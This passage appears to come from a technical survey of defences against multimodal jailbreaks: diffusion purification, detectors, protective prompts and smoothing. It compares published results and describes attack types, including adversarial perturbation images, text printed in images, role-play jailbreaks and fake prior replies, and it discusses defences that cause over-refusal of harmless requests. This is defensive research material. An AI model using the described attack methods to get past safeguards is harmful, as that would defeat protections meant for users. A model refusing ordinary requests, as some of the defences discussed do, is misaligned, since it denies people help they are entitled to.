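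3. Run the diffusion model backwards from *t*\* to 0. At each small step it estimates which nearby images are more probable at the current noise level, moves the picture towards them and adds a little fresh randomness.
4. Pass the result to the classifier.

On a common schedule, β rises evenly from 0.1 to 20. At *t*\* = 0.1 the mixture is then about 0.95*x*ₐ + 0.32ε, with pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1. An attack limit of 8/255 is about 0.06 on this scale, so the noise at a typical pixel is roughly five times larger than the biggest change the attacker may make. The noise hides the perturbation, but the outline of a dog or a car spans hundreds of pixels, so the diffusion model can still recover it.

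If too little noise is added, part of the perturbation remains, and the backward run may preserve it as if it were detail. Too much noise means the diffusion model has to fill in what was covered, and the result may be a convincing picture of something else. In tests on CIFAR-10's small photographs, accuracy on clean images fell steadily as *t*\* increased, while accuracy on attacked images first rose and then fell. The best setting was between 0.075 and 0.15, depending on the attack. Under one attack designed for purifiers, raising *t*\* from 0.075 to 0.1 increased accuracy from 77.4% to 81.4% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.0% to 89.0%. Nie and colleagues also proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images can only move closer together as noise is added, but the proof doesn't establish how much noise can be added before an image's content is lost.

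The answer depends on how fine a detail the model has to detect. A classifier that only had to tell whether a face wore glasses still got 93.8% of clean portraits right at *t*\* = 0.5, where the schedule above gives the original image a weight of 0.28 and the noise a weight of 0.96. A question about the number on a distant house would have become unanswerable at a much lower *t*\*.

DiffPure needs no examples of attacks and no change to the classifier. Nie and colleagues say that the backward run is too slow for real-time use, and that the method can't repair attacks on an image's colours because diffusion models are sensitive to colour.

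### The first test against jailbreak images

DiffPure was attractive for multimodal models, which are expensive to retrain, because it doesn't depend on the model it protects. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2023) built images that made MiniGPT-4 follow a wide range of harmful instructions, and then looked for a defence against them. They ruled out adversarial training (retraining a model on attacked inputs) because of its cost. They also noted that a jailbreaker doesn't need to keep a perturbation invisible, so a defence that covers only tiny changes would be inadequate.

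They applied DiffPure with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general-purpose image generator, at three noise levels. The columns give the weight of the noise in the mixture, √(1 − α). Each figure is the share of replies to RealToxicityPrompts that were toxic in at least one respect. The share was 34.8% with an ordinary image.

| Limit on the attack | No defence | Noise 0.25 | Noise 0.5 | Noise 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
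| 16/255 | 53.6% | 49.8% | 37.5% | 48.1% |
| 32/255 | 59.4% | 48.8% | 32.7% | 36.1% |
| 64/255 | 67.2% | 29.9% | 37.1% | 39.3% |
| None | 66.0% | 33.8% | 32.8% | 31.0% |

The middle setting brought every attack back to about the level of an ordinary image. At the other two settings, the weakest attack was the hardest to remove, although in theory a larger perturbation should need more noise to cover it. Each row appears to come from a single attacked image, so chance differences in how the diffusion model redrew that image may explain the pattern.

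The test also shows that cleaning the image can't prevent every toxic reply. MiniGPT-4 gave toxic replies to these prompts about a third of the time even with a harmless picture attached, and a perfect purifier wouldn't lower that rate. Qi and colleagues concluded that DiffPure reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, and warned that an attack designed to get past the purifier might work better.

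### DiffPure-VLM: a model that tolerates the remaining noise

Wang and colleagues looked more closely at what light purification leaves behind. They subtracted the original clean image from the purified one and examined the distribution of the differences. One of their measures was kurtosis,

Kurt[*X*] = E[((*X* − μ)/σ)⁴],

which is exactly 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are more common. The attacker's perturbation had a clearly non-normal distribution. After purification with 50 to 150 steps of a diffusion model whose full run has 1,000, the remaining difference looked much more like ordinary random noise. Light purification had not removed the perturbation so much as turned it into something without a purpose.

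This fits the results of running DiffPure in front of an unmodified MiniGPT-4. With 50 steps, the share of toxic replies fell to 45.0%, 45.5% and 44.5% for attacks of 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255. The three attacks had very different strengths before purification, but afterwards they all had about the same effect as random noise on a clean image (44.1%). More steps lowered the share to 37.6% for the weakest attack but had little effect on the others.

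If purification leaves behind random noise, a model that handles noise safely should be safe after purification. DiffPure-VLM combines purification with such a model. To train the model, the team built a dataset called Robust-VLGuard, with 4,467 general instructions and 2,000 safety examples. Half of the safety examples concern the attached picture. The other half pair a harmful request with an unrelated photograph or no picture at all, because perturbation attacks often use an image that has nothing to do with the request. The team added random noise to 70% of the training images and adjusted only the vision encoder (plus the connector in MiniGPT-4), which took about three hours on one graphics processor. DiffPure-VLM is only partly an input filter, because it also requires retraining part of the model.

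When MiniGPT-4 was attacked at 32/255, toxic replies made up 59.4% with no defence, 45.5% with purification alone, 53.7% with safety training alone and 13.6% with both. Some of the drop to 13.6% comes from the safety training, which lowered the figure for clean images from 34.8% to 16.0%. But the training did little against the attack until purification had turned the perturbation into noise. Adding purification to the safety-trained version of InternVL2, a stronger model, cut toxic replies from 70.6% to 33.4%, close to its 29.9% on clean images. Fifty steps were too few for the strongest attack, and the team recommends 100.

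The retraining had a modest effect on usefulness. On MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability scored out of 100, InternVL2 fell from 59.9 to 56.2 and LLaVA-1.5 from 33.0 to 30.3, while MiniGPT-4 stayed about the same.

Wang and colleagues also compared DiffPure with JailGuard on two versions of LLaVA-1.5, one retrained on an older safety dataset called VLGuard and the other on their own dataset. The attack limit was 32/255, and the figures are again the share of replies that were toxic.

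| Version of LLaVA-1.5 | Attacked, no filter | JailGuard | DiffPure | Clean image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained on VLGuard | 70.4% | 52.1% | 51.1% | 50.3% |
| Retrained on Robust-VLGuard | 62.5% | 48.9% | 43.9% | 43.6% |

On the first version, DiffPure and JailGuard performed almost equally, and both came close to the clean-image level. DiffPure's five-point advantage on the second version depends on a model trained to expect noise. The comparison is therefore good evidence for pairing DiffPure with such a model, but weak evidence that purification is generally better than mutation checks. It also omits JailGuard's false alarms and the detail that DiffPure removes from honest users' images.

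### DiffCAP: stopping when the embedding settles

DiffPure uses the same noise level for every image, although a faint perturbation needs less noise than a strong one. DiffCAP, introduced by Fu and colleagues, chooses the level for each image using its embedding, the vector that an encoder such as CLIP produces from it. A little noise moves an attacked image's embedding a long way because it breaks the perturbation. Once the noise has overwhelmed the perturbation, further noise moves the embedding less.

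1. Compute the embedding of the incoming image.
2. Add a small amount of noise and compute the embedding again.
3. Compare the last two embeddings by cosine similarity. If it is below a threshold τ, return to step 2.
4. Once the similarity reaches τ, run the diffusion model backwards from that noise level and pass the result to the multimodal model.

To set τ, the team added noise to 100 pairs of clean and attacked images until the similarity scores of the two groups were statistically indistinguishable. The average score at that point was 0.96. Other sample sizes and versions of CLIP gave almost the same value.

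The table shows CIDEr scores for LLaVA-1.5 captions on 500 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes.

| Defence | Clean | Attack of 2/255 | Attack of 4/255 | Attack of 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| DiffPure | 106.5 | 108.4 | 105.0 | 100.0 |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 | 119.6 | 116.9 | 109.7 |

DiffCAP restored nearly all of the lost quality, did less damage to clean images than DiffPure, and took about half as long per image. Its score on clean COCO images was higher than with no defence, but its score on clean Flickr30k images was slightly lower (75.0 compared with 77.5), so it probably doesn't improve captions in general. In a classification test on CalTech101, accuracy under a 4/255 attack was slightly higher with DiffPure (83.1%) than with DiffCAP (80.9%).

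Where the cleaning happens matters. CLIPure, a related method, corrects the embedding directly instead of the pixels. In the classification test it reached 80.1%, about as good as DiffCAP, but in the caption test at 2/255 it scored 4.9, hardly better than no defence. Fu and colleagues suggest that this is because CLIPure corrects only the single vector that summarises the whole image. A classifier needs only that vector, but a captioning model reads the vectors of the individual patches, where the attack was still present.

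The stopping rule has a weakness that the headline results don't show. For attacks stronger than 4/255, Fu and colleagues set a minimum noise level of 0.04 by hand to make sure the cleaning was sufficient. A defender doesn't know how strong the next attack will be, so they would have to apply the minimum to every image and lose some of the benefit of adapting the noise level.

DiffCAP's evidence on jailbreaks is thin. DiffCAP tested the attack of Qi and colleagues on MiniGPT-4 with 40 harmful prompts. The model gave 16 policy-violating answers with a clean image, 24 with the attacked image and 14 after purification. The difference of two between clean and purified images is too small to be meaningful. As before, cleaning the image only restored the model's normal behaviour, which was to comply with about 40% of the requests. Results were similar for an attack that makes MiniGPT-4 describe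 a scene of the attacker's choosing. After purification, its descriptions were only slightly closer to the attacker's text than its descriptions of clean images were.

### CIDER: denoising as a detector

Denoising can also reveal attacks that it fails to neutralise. In *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) noticed that an image optimised to draw out harmful answers has an embedding closer to harmful requests than an ordinary photograph does. This closeness alone was a poor signal because it varied too much between requests. But it dropped noticeably when they denoised an attacked image, and changed much less when they denoised a clean one.

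Their detector, CIDER, measures that drop. It computes the embedding of the user's text and of the original image, using the encoders of LLaVA-1.5. It then denoises the image for up to 350 steps and computes a new embedding every 50 steps. CIDER refuses the request if, for any of the denoised versions,

cos(*E*ₜₑₓₜ, *E*ₒᵣᵢ) − cos(*E*ₜₑₓₜ, *E*_den) > τ,

where *E*ₒᵣᵢ is the embedding of the original image and *E*_den that of the denoised one. If the image passes, the model receives the original and not the denoised version. The team set τ so that 95% of clean images would pass when paired with harmful requests.

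CIDER detected 79.69% of attacks in a test that combined 160 harmful requests with attacked images from Qi and colleagues. It detected 93.87% in a test of a different perturbation attack. The detection rate is the same whichever model CIDER protects, because detection doesn't use that model. With CIDER in place, the attack success rate fell from 60% to 0% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 57% to 9% on MiniGPT-4.

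JailGuard's detection rate in the same test varied widely with the model that answered the altered copies. It detected 32.25% of the attacks with InstructBLIP, 39.50% with LLaVA-1.5, 69.50% with MiniGPT-4, 77.50% with Qwen-VL and 94.00% with GPT-4V. Xu and colleagues attribute the range to the models' safety training. This is plausible because JailGuard counts unanimous refusals as detections, so part of the 94% may be GPT-4V refusing harmful requests it would have refused anyway. Adding JailGuard to GPT-4V, InstructBLIP or Qwen-VL slightly raised the attack success rate. The figure for MiniGPT-4 is well below the 88% recall that JailGuard's developers measured on the same model, but their collection contained only attacks that had already succeeded.

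CIDER's weakness is that it also harms ordinary use. Scores on MM-Vet fell by about 30%, even though the threshold should have stopped only one clean image in twenty. Xu and colleagues blame the drop on CIDER's strict policy of refusing outright. The way they set the threshold probably contributed. They used clean photographs paired with unrelated harmful requests, so the text and image matched poorly to begin with and denoising could reduce the match only slightly. Ordinary users ask about what is in the picture. If a user asks about a bird and denoising blurs it, the match falls as it would if denoising had removed an attack, and CIDER can reject the image.

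The team also tried a gentler version that passes the denoised image to the model instead of refusing. This restored almost all of the usefulness but gave up much of the protection, since many harmful requests still succeeded. Detection also worked with a denoiser that needs less computation. Non-local means, a traditional filter that averages similar-looking patches of an image, left an average attack success rate of 5.1% across four models, compared with 3.2% for the diffusion model, and was slightly worse for general tasks.

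### Words and scenes are content

All of these methods rely on the attack being something a clean image would not contain. Text-in-image attacks break this assumption because ordinary photographs often contain words. Signs, labels and book covers are common in the data that diffusion models learn from, and a good purifier should restore them with the rest of the image.

The arithmetic of DiffPure also suggests that large print survives purification. At *t*\* = 0.1, the gap between black letters and a white background is about 1.9 on the scale where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. Averaged over a 10-by-10-pixel piece of a letter, the noise shrinks to about 0.03, so the letter stands out clearly. A perturbation of 0.06 that changes sign from pixel to pixel averages out to almost nothing over the same area. A purifier can therefore remove the perturbation while keeping the larger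 features of the picture, which include large print.

Fu and colleagues' results on TextVQA, a set of questions about words in photographs, support this indirectly. LLaVA-1.5 answered 37.1% of the questions correctly with clean images, 28.3% after DiffCAP and 20.9% after DiffPure. Purification does damage text, especially small text, but the model could still read much of it. An attacker can choose large letters, whereas an honest user with a photographed receipt can't. (The diffusion model in DiffPure-VLM also works at only 256 by 256 pixels, so a full page would lose its small print just from the resizing.)

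Adding enough noise to remove even large words would also damage the rest of the image. Wang and colleagues found that image content changed substantially at 500 steps, and at 750 steps the picture had little to do with the original, so whatever the user wanted to ask about would be lost.

Denoising also can't remove the danger when it lies in what the picture shows. If a user uploads a photograph of a weapon and asks how to build it, the cleaned photograph still shows the weapon. In a split-intent attack, each part of the image can also be an ordinary, noise-free picture. CIDER has no advantage here, because denoising a clear photograph or a line of large print should change its match with the request only slightly.

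The evaluations of DiffPure-VLM, DiffCAP and CIDER all used perturbations, so none measured this limit directly. Xu and colleagues say that CIDER targets only optimised perturbations and that its effect on other jailbreaks is uncertain. For requests printed in images, they suggest text recognition software, which can extract the words for a separate check but can't detect perturbations, since these contain no text. Other systems, such as BlueSuffix and UniGuard, combine an image step with changes to the model's text input.

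## Protective prompts, alone and combined with an image step

A protective prompt adds instructions for how the model should treat an attack, but leaves the attack in the input. This suits attacks that place text in an image, since the text stays readable after denoising. A model that can read and follow that text may also be able to refuse it.

### The self-reminder

The best-known early version protected text-only chatbots. In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) added text before and after each user request. Before the request, they asked for a responsible answer with no harmful or misleading content. After it, they repeated the point, starting "Remember, you should be a responsible ChatGPT".

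The idea for the wrapper came from the jailbreaks. Of the 58 jailbreak prompts in the team's collection, 57 told the model to play a character exempt from the usual rules. If a user's text can put the model into a role, the developer's text might too, and the wrapper makes the responsible role the outermost one. The team combined the 58 prompts with ten harmful requests and ran each combination five times.

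| Model | Attack success without reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.2% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2 | 14.2% | 5.0% |
| Vicuna | 86.7% | 69.6% |

All four models are from 2023, so the rates are out of date, but the contrast between them is still useful. The reminder stopped between 65% and 77% of the attacks that succeeded without it on the first three models, but only 20% on Vicuna, whose developers had not emphasised safety in its training. Xie and colleagues conclude that a reminder works only if training has already taught the model the values in question. MiniGPT-4 uses Vicuna as its language model, which helps explain why the self-reminder caught so few attacks in the JailGuard comparison.

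Using only one half of the wrapper gave weaker protection than using both, and the first half was more useful than the second. The reminder did poorly when the attacker's text included a made-up reply in which ChatGPT had already accepted its new role. In a test on extracting email addresses, the reminder cut the success rate of an ordinary jailbreak from 62.6% to 21.0%, but it cut the success rate of the version with the made-up reply only from 93.2% to 80.0%.

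With the reminder, ChatGPT's scores on ordinary language tasks changed by less than two points on ten of twelve tests. The largest loss, from 72.9% to 69.0%, was on a task with a "neutral" option, which the model chose more often with the reminder. Its responses also mentioned its responsibilities as an AI more often, which could annoy users with harmless requests.

### AdaShield

A general reminder doesn't mention the image. In *AdaShield*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) wrote a protective prompt specifically for text-in-image attacks. The fixed version, AdaShield-S, goes before the user's request and instructs the model to examine the image for text or objects that suggest harm, then consider the image and the instruction together. The model should answer "I am sorry" if the content is harmful and carry out the instruction otherwise.

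Without that last part, CogVLM scored 14.3 out of 100 on MM-Vet, a test of general ability, compared with 45.9 with the full prompt.

The adaptive version, AdaShield-A, builds a pool of more specific prompts in advance and chooses one for each request:

1. The protected model receives a harmful example together with the current protective prompt.
2. If the model complies, a second language model reads the failed prompt and the harmful answer, and writes a better prompt. This repeats until the protected model refuses.
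3. The developers test the new prompt on a few other attacks, use GPT-4 to produce rephrased versions, and store the prompts that work along with the example that led to them.
4. When a user's request arrives, CLIP turns its text and image into vectors, which AdaShield-A joins into one vector *z*. It looks for the stored example *i* whose vector *z*ᵢ has the highest cosine similarity cos(*z*, *z*ᵢ).
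5. If that similarity exceeds 0.7, the matching prompt goes before the request. If not, AdaShield-A treats the request as harmless and adds nothing.

The team built the pool from 206 attacks and tested it on 1,878 others from the same two collections, MM-SafetyBench and FigStep. The attack success rates below are the share of answers that a GPT model judged unsafe. The table includes a simpler prompt that the FigStep paper proposed as a defence against its own attack.

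| Model | Protective prompt | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 67.7% | 87.2% | 36.8 |
| | FigStep's own | 59.4% | 80.9% | 33.1 |
| | AdaShield-S | 20.6% | 35.6% | 35.2 |
| | AdaShield-A | 15.4% | 22.3% | 36.3 |
| CogVLM | None | 71.8% | 62.7% | 50.0 |
| | FigStep's own | 25.8% | 16.1% | 27.4 |
| | AdaShield-S | 9.1% | 0% | 45.9 |
| | AdaShield-A | 1.4% | 0% | 51.0 |
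| MiniGPT-v2 | None | 23.9% | 3.3% | 14.8 |
| | FigStep's own | 17.8% | 0% | 0.9 |
| | AdaShield-S | 0% | 0% | 1.4 |
| | AdaShield-A | 0% | 0% | 13.9 |

Wang and colleagues also published a less reliable set of success rates, which count an attack as successful unless the answer contains a refusal phrase such as "I am sorry". AdaShield's prompt instructs the model to use that exact phrase. By this count, FigStep succeeded in 95.7% of attempts on the undefended MiniGPT-v2, while the GPT judge rated only 3.3% of the answers unsafe. The same problem affects their finding that a protective prompt must specify the wording of a refusal. When they replaced "I am sorry" with an instruction not to engage, FigStep's success rate on CogVLM rose from 0% to 80.8%, but some of the answers counted as successes may have been refusals in other words.

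On MiniGPT-v2, the fixed prompt blocked every attack but also nearly every useful answer. AdaShield-A avoided blocking useful answers mainly by omitting the prompt when a request looked unlike the stored attacks. Choosing the best-matching prompt mattered less. On LLaVA, the keyword-based attack success rate for MM-SafetyBench was 18.2% with a random prompt from the pool and 15.2% with the matched prompt.

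Deciding when to leave the prompt out was probably easier in this test than it would be in practice, because the stored attacks and the test attacks shared the same formats, and MM-Vet's ordinary photographs and charts look quite different. An attack in a new format could fall below the 0.7 threshold and reach the model with no protective prompt. The team did test topics that were missing from the pool, but kept the attack format the same. With prompts built only from seven openly harmful topics, attacks on six subtler ones, such as financial advice and political lobbying, succeeded 27.4% of the time, compared with 16.8% for a pool built from all the topics.

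Very specific prompts can also make the model refuse too much. One prompt in the pool tells the model to start with "I am sorry" and give no financial suggestions of any kind. An honest user whose question about a savings chart matches the stored example would get no help.

The best wording also varies by model. A shorter prompt that only asks the model to check the image let through 0.2% of FigStep attacks on LLaVA and 24.4% on CogVLM. The full fixed prompt let through 26.1% on LLaVA and none on CogVLM. So a developer can't safely reuse a protective prompt on another model without retesting it. Researchers still use AdaShield for comparison, for example in *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), and both versions kept attack success low in the independent tests of *MMJ-Bench* (2024).

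### Refusing more, or telling requests apart

A lower attack success rate can mean that the model has become better at recognising harmful requests, or just that it refuses more of everything. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these effects in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*. They showed LLaVA-1.5 harmful and harmless requests from MM-SafetyBench, in which the harmful words appear only in the image. They had the model choose between complying and refusing, rather than write a full answer, and recorded the probability *p* it gave to refusing. To offset any preference for one answer label, they repeated each question with the labels swapped and averaged the two results.

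The first effect, which they call safety shift, is a general rise in refusal. For a defence δ and a group of requests *D*, they measure it as

shift = E[*p*(*x*; δ)] − E[*p*(*x*)],

where *x* ranges over *D*, separately for harmful and harmless requests. The second effect, harmfulness discrimination, is a wider gap between the two groups:

change in distance = Dist(*P*ᵟ_harmless, *P*ᵟ_harmful) − Dist(*P*_harmless, *P*_harmful).

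Each *P* is the distribution of refusal probabilities in one group, δ marks the defended model, and Dist is a standard measure of the difference between distributions, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

A pure shift can still be useful. Suppose the model refuses when *p* reaches 0.5, and *p* is 0.45 for a harmful request and 0.20 for a harmless one. A prompt that adds 0.10 to both leaves the gap unchanged, but the model now refuses the harmful request and still answers the harmless one. If the prompt adds 0.35 instead, the model refuses both.

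The team tested three protective prompts: AdaShield's fixed prompt with an extra opening sentence, a detailed safety policy, and a set of six example exchanges, half of them refusals. All three mainly made the model more likely to refuse harmful and harmless requests alike, without reliably widening the gap between the two refusal rates. Retraining the model for safety had a similar effect. Methods that restate the request, for instance by having the model first describe the image or identify the user's intention, made it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Masking or flipping the image had little effect on either the overall tendency to refuse or the ability to distinguish the two kinds of request.

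Long and colleagues found the same pattern on three newer multimodal models (LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2-VL and Pixtral) and on a text-only Llama model. But the measurement is indirect. LLaVA was more cautious when it chose between two options than when it wrote an answer, and the refusal rates from the two formats had a rank correlation of only 0.59 across defences. The study is therefore good evidence of the direction of each effect but weaker evidence of its size.

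Long and colleagues' results for written answers also differ from AdaShield's. They found that AdaShield's fixed prompt raised the share of harmful MM-SafetyBench requests that LLaVA-1.5-13B refused from 10% to just 18%. Using the same sort of keyword count, the AdaShield team saw refusals rise from about 24% to 76% on the same model. Long and colleagues used only images that combine a generated picture with printed words, and they put the text in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), whereas AdaShield puts it directly before the user's request. Either difference might matter, and the gap is large enough to justify testing a prompt in the exact position where it will be used.

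### What a protective prompt depends on

A protective prompt is additional input to the same model. It adds no information about the image and removes none of the attacker's content. It works only if the model recognises the danger and then gives the protective prompt priority over the request.

Some combinations that Long and colleagues tried illustrate both requirements. In the table, "intention first" means that LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote the essential intention of a request and received this as a hint before answering. In the last row, the model wrote a description of the image and then answered from the description alone.

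| Defence | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 98% |
| AdaShield's fixed prompt | 12% | 96% |
| Intention first | 7% | 98% |
| Intention first, with the prompt | 36% | 97% |
| Description instead of image, with the prompt | 96% | 25% |

Putting the intention into words hardly changed the model's behaviour without a prompt telling it to act on what it had found. The prompt had little effect while the harm was still hidden in the image. Using both produced three times as many refusals as the prompt alone, but the model still answered nearly two thirds of the harmful requests. Refusals rose less in the larger version of LLaVA, from 18% with the prompt to 27% with both. Removing the image made the model far more likely to refuse both harmful and harmless questions.

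Perturbation attacks can defeat either requirement. If altered pixels make the model recognise a different scene, a reminder to inspect the image will direct it to the wrong scene. If the attacker has optimised the image to make a harmful reply probable, the reminder has to outweigh the image's effect. Wang and colleagues say that AdaShield doesn't cover such attacks. Prompt injection poses the priority problem in another form, because a warning about hidden instructions is only one more instruction in the context. This also affects agents that read screens.

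An image step could help by weakening the perturbation before the model reads the reminder. Three systems combine the two in different ways.

### UniGuard: fixed noise and a short instruction

In *UNIGUARD*, Oh, Jin and colleagues (2024) add a pattern of noise to the image instead of trying to remove the attacker's. They compute the pattern once, on LLaVA-1.5, and then add it to every incoming image. Given an attacked image *v*ₐ, the system prompt *s* and a collection of harmful sentences *c*ᵢ, they look for the noise *v* that makes those sentences least probable:

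minimise Σ log *p*(*c*ᵢ | *s*, *v*ₐ + *v*), subject to ‖*v*‖∞ ≤ ε.

The text step adds either a plain sentence telling the model not to include harmful content or a string of tokens that need not make sense to a human reader. The tokens come from a search like the attacker's, but with the opposite goal.

The team tested UniGuard against an attack that combined unlimited pixel changes with toxic text prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. An attack succeeded if the reply was toxic, judged by nearly the same measure as in the DiffPure-VLM tests.

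| Defence on LLaVA-1.5 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 81.6% |
| Plain sentence only | 67.4% |
| Optimised text only (16 tokens) | 56.2% |
| Noise only, limit 32/255 | 53.7% |
| Noise only, limit 64/255 | 38.8% |
| Slight blur | 39.0% |
| DiffPure | 40.4% |
| Noise and plain sentence | 25.7% |
| Noise and optimised text | 25.2% |

The image step reduced attack success more than the protective prompt did, but both helped. Even with the stronger noise, adding a prompt lowered the attack success rate by about 13 more points. With noise added, the plain sentence did almost as well as the specially searched tokens, so the search was hardly worth the effort.

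Only UniGuard had a text step in the comparison with DiffPure, though Oh and colleagues present its 15-point advantage as a win for their method. The stronger noise on its own was about as good as DiffPure, and so was a slight blur. The table therefore supports adding a protective prompt to an image step, but gives little evidence about which image step is best. Comparing the image steps would require testing DiffPure or the blur with the same sentence added, which the table does not include.

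UniGuard's advantage on harmless questions was much larger. LLaVA correctly answered 82.0% of 1,000 questions about photographs with no defence, 81.8% with the noise and optimised text, and 77.2% with the noise and plain sentence. The blur lowered accuracy by two points, and DiffPure lowered it to 41.2%. DiffPure's effect here is far greater than the drop in caption quality it caused in the DiffCAP study, so it may reflect the settings used here.

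A model guarded by UniGuard doesn't always refuse. In one published example, it continued a provocative text prompt but replaced the insults with milder language. This counts as a success on the toxicity measure, but it doesn't show that UniGuard would stop a calm, polite answer containing dangerous instructions.

### BlueSuffix: clean the image, rewrite the request, add a hint

*BLUESUFFIX* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) combines three steps. DiffPure cleans the image. A language model, either GPT-4o or an open Llama model, rewrites the user's request in more detail while keeping its meaning. A small model based on GPT-2 then writes a short suffix as the protective prompt.

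The team trained the suffix writer by reinforcement learning. It proposes a suffix, LLaVA answers the complete input, and GPT-4o gives a reward of 1 if the answer is harmless and 0 if it is harmful. The training maximises

E[*R*(*y*) − β *D*_KL(π ‖ π_ref)],

where *R*(*y*) is the reward for answer *y*, π is the suffix writer and π_ref is the original GPT-2. The second term is a penalty for moving too far from ordinary GPT-2 text, and β sets its weight.

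The experiments also tested DiffPure and an ordinary safety prompt, alone and together, so they provide the most direct evidence of what a prompt and an image step each contribute. The figures are attack success rates on LLaVA-1.5.

| Attack | Part attacked | No defence | DiffPure | Safety prompt | Both | BlueSuffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAA | image | 57.5% | 42.5% | 50.0% | 35.0% | 0% |
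| ImgJP | image | 75.0% | 45.0% | 34.0% | 19.0% | 0% |
| GCG | text | 60.0% | 59.0% | 21.0% | 21.0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | text | 80.0% | 80.0% | 27.0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| BAP | both | 61.0% | 32.5% | 28.4% | 11.8% | 4.7% |

DiffPure changes only the image, so it did not help against attacks in the text, while the safety prompt stopped many of them. Against attacks in the image, the prompt's effect varied greatly. It stopped over half of the ImgJP attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but had little effect on VAA, the perturbation attack also used in earlier tests of DiffPure.

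Where both steps worked on LLaVA, their effects roughly multiplied. ImgJP succeeded 75% of the time with no defense. DiffPure alone left 60% of those successes and the prompt alone left 45%, so independent effects would together leave 27%, for a success rate of about 20%. The measured rate was 19%. On MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, combining the steps helped less. BAP succeeded on MiniGPT-4 22.8% of the time with DiffPure, 21.4% with the prompt and 16.1% with both. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, either step alone cut BAP's success rate from about 41% to below 3%, and the combination was no better.

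BlueSuffix did best in every row, but much of its success comes from the language models it adds. Zhao and colleagues removed its steps one at a time and found that the rewritten request was often enough for the protected model to detect the harm. This agrees with the discrimination effect that Long and colleagues found for restated requests. The rewriter worked better combined with the suffix than with the image cleaner. Without the suffix, however, its more detailed version of a request was sometimes a stronger jailbreak than the original.

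The suffix writer uses the image less than the paper suggests. It receives only the rewritten text, so its suffix can't reflect anything that appears only in the image. Images did influence its training, through LLaVA's answers. To show that the suffix uses information from both the image and the text, the team estimated the mutual information between the input and the answer, which measures how much one reveals about the other. The estimate rose from 4.37 to 4.47 when they counted the suffix as part of the input. But in theory, adding a variable can never lower mutual information, so a small rise is weak evidence.

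BlueSuffix worked on attacks outside its training data. On requests from another collection, RedTeam-2K, it cut BAP's success on LLaVA from 80.2% to 7.1%. It also reduced harmful answers from 33.8% to 8.0% when the harmful request came with a clean image and no jailbreak, which denoising can't do. On MiniGPT-4, 17.0% of these plain requests still succeeded. Most harmless requests passed through the whole system about as well as through DiffPure alone.

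### CoDefend: a prefix for accuracy

*CODEFEND* (Zhu, Hua and colleagues, 2025) uses added text for a different purpose, which is to recover the correct answer. The attacks it studies mostly make a model misdescribe an image, so refusing would not help.

The image step is a diffusion model that, unlike DiffPure's, they trained on pairs of attacked and clean images, with an instruction to remove the adversarial noise. For the text step, they searched for prefixes *p* that help the models BLIP and BLIP-2 to answer a question *q* correctly about a cleaned image *x̂*:

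minimise *L*(*B*(*x̂*; *p* + *q*), *y*),

where *B* is the model, *y* the right answer and *L* the error. They then trained a Llama-2 model on the results so that it could write a prefix for any new question.

When the training data included every type of attack, adding the prefix to the cleaned image left accuracy unchanged or improved it. On BLIP-2, for example, accuracy under one attack rose from 45.2% to 54.8%. Judging from the published percentages, the test sets had only 18 to 32 questions each, so this gain is three more correct answers, and most of the other gains are just one.

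The results were worse when the training data contained only one attack, BARD, and the test sets used other attacks. These test sets were larger, with over a hundred questions each.

| BLIP under an unfamiliar attack | No defence | DiffPure | CoDefend's image step | Image step and prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLAttack | 50.4% | 44.5% | 58.8% | 50.4% |
| BSA | 61.8% | 50.4% | 64.1% | 56.5% |
| Transfer attack | 53.5% | 74.8% | 89.0% | 82.7% |

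The prefix lowered BLIP's accuracy by six to eight points in all three cases. Under VLAttack, this cancelled the whole benefit of cleaning, and under BSA, it left BLIP less accurate than with no defence. On BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, the prefix either made no difference or raised accuracy by up to four points. Zhu and colleagues had used BARD only against those two models, so the prefix writer may have learned what suited them. The trained image step is the more dependable half of CoDefend, since it beat DiffPure in most of these tests.

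## What the formal arguments guarantee

The best-developed guarantees for input filters come from randomised smoothing, a technique from research on image classifiers. A smoothed system makes random changes to many copies of an input, runs the model on each copy and follows the majority answer. The attacker can choose the input but not the random changes, so the majority answer is harder to control than any single answer.

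### From SmoothLLM to SmoothVLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, applied the idea to text jailbreaks that append a string of odd-looking characters to a harmful request. Their defence makes *N* copies of the prompt and replaces some characters in each at random. The model answers every copy, a judge decides which answers are jailbroken, and the user gets one of the answers that match the majority verdict. Without a defence, the GCG attack succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. With more than six copies, it succeeded less than 1% of the time on both.

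The guarantee assumes that the attack is "*k*-unstable", meaning that it fails exactly when at least *k* characters of the added string have changed. Elementary probability then gives the chance that random replacements change at least *k* of those characters, and from that the chance that the vote is correct.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors*, extended this to images with a defence called SmoothVLM. The attacker controls a small patch of the image and can set its pixels to any values. SmoothVLM makes *N* copies of the image, blacks out a share *p* of the pixels in each at random, runs the model on every copy and follows the majority.

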